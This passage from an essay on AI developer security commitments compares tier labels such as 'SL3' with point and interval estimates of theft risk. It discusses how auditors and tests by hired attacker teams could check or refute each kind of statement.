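The tier is the easiest to use in a contract or policy, provided everyone agrees whether it means the goal or the controls. A promise to keep the chance of theft below 12% would probably leave the company arguing with its regulator over whose estimate to use, even though it sounds stricter. An auditor can check the SL3 controls one by one, but she can't inspect a probability that way. She can ask whom the developer consulted, what those people had seen, and whether the developer left out the experts with the most alarming estimates. The longer statement lets her check the controls and ask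 these questions about the estimate.

The statements also differ in how easily a test could prove them wrong. Suppose the developer hires 20 teams that match the description of the attackers. If each team had a 12% chance of success, six or more would succeed only about 3% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the point estimate. Equally strong evidence against the interval would take 13 or more successes, which even a 40% chance would produce only about 2% of the time. Neither result would contradict "SL3 protection" unless somebody had defined "likely".

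A wide interval reflects ignorance more honestly but is harder to refute, and a range of 0% to 100% could never be wrong. A developer could therefore choose a range so wide that no test would contradict it. A regulator could discourage this by requiring better defences or better evidence when the top of the range is too high. The developer would then have a reason to narrow the range, and could use the hired teams to do so. It would also have to state the attacker and the dates alongside the figures, since people in a hurry will tend to shorten the whole statement to "SL3".
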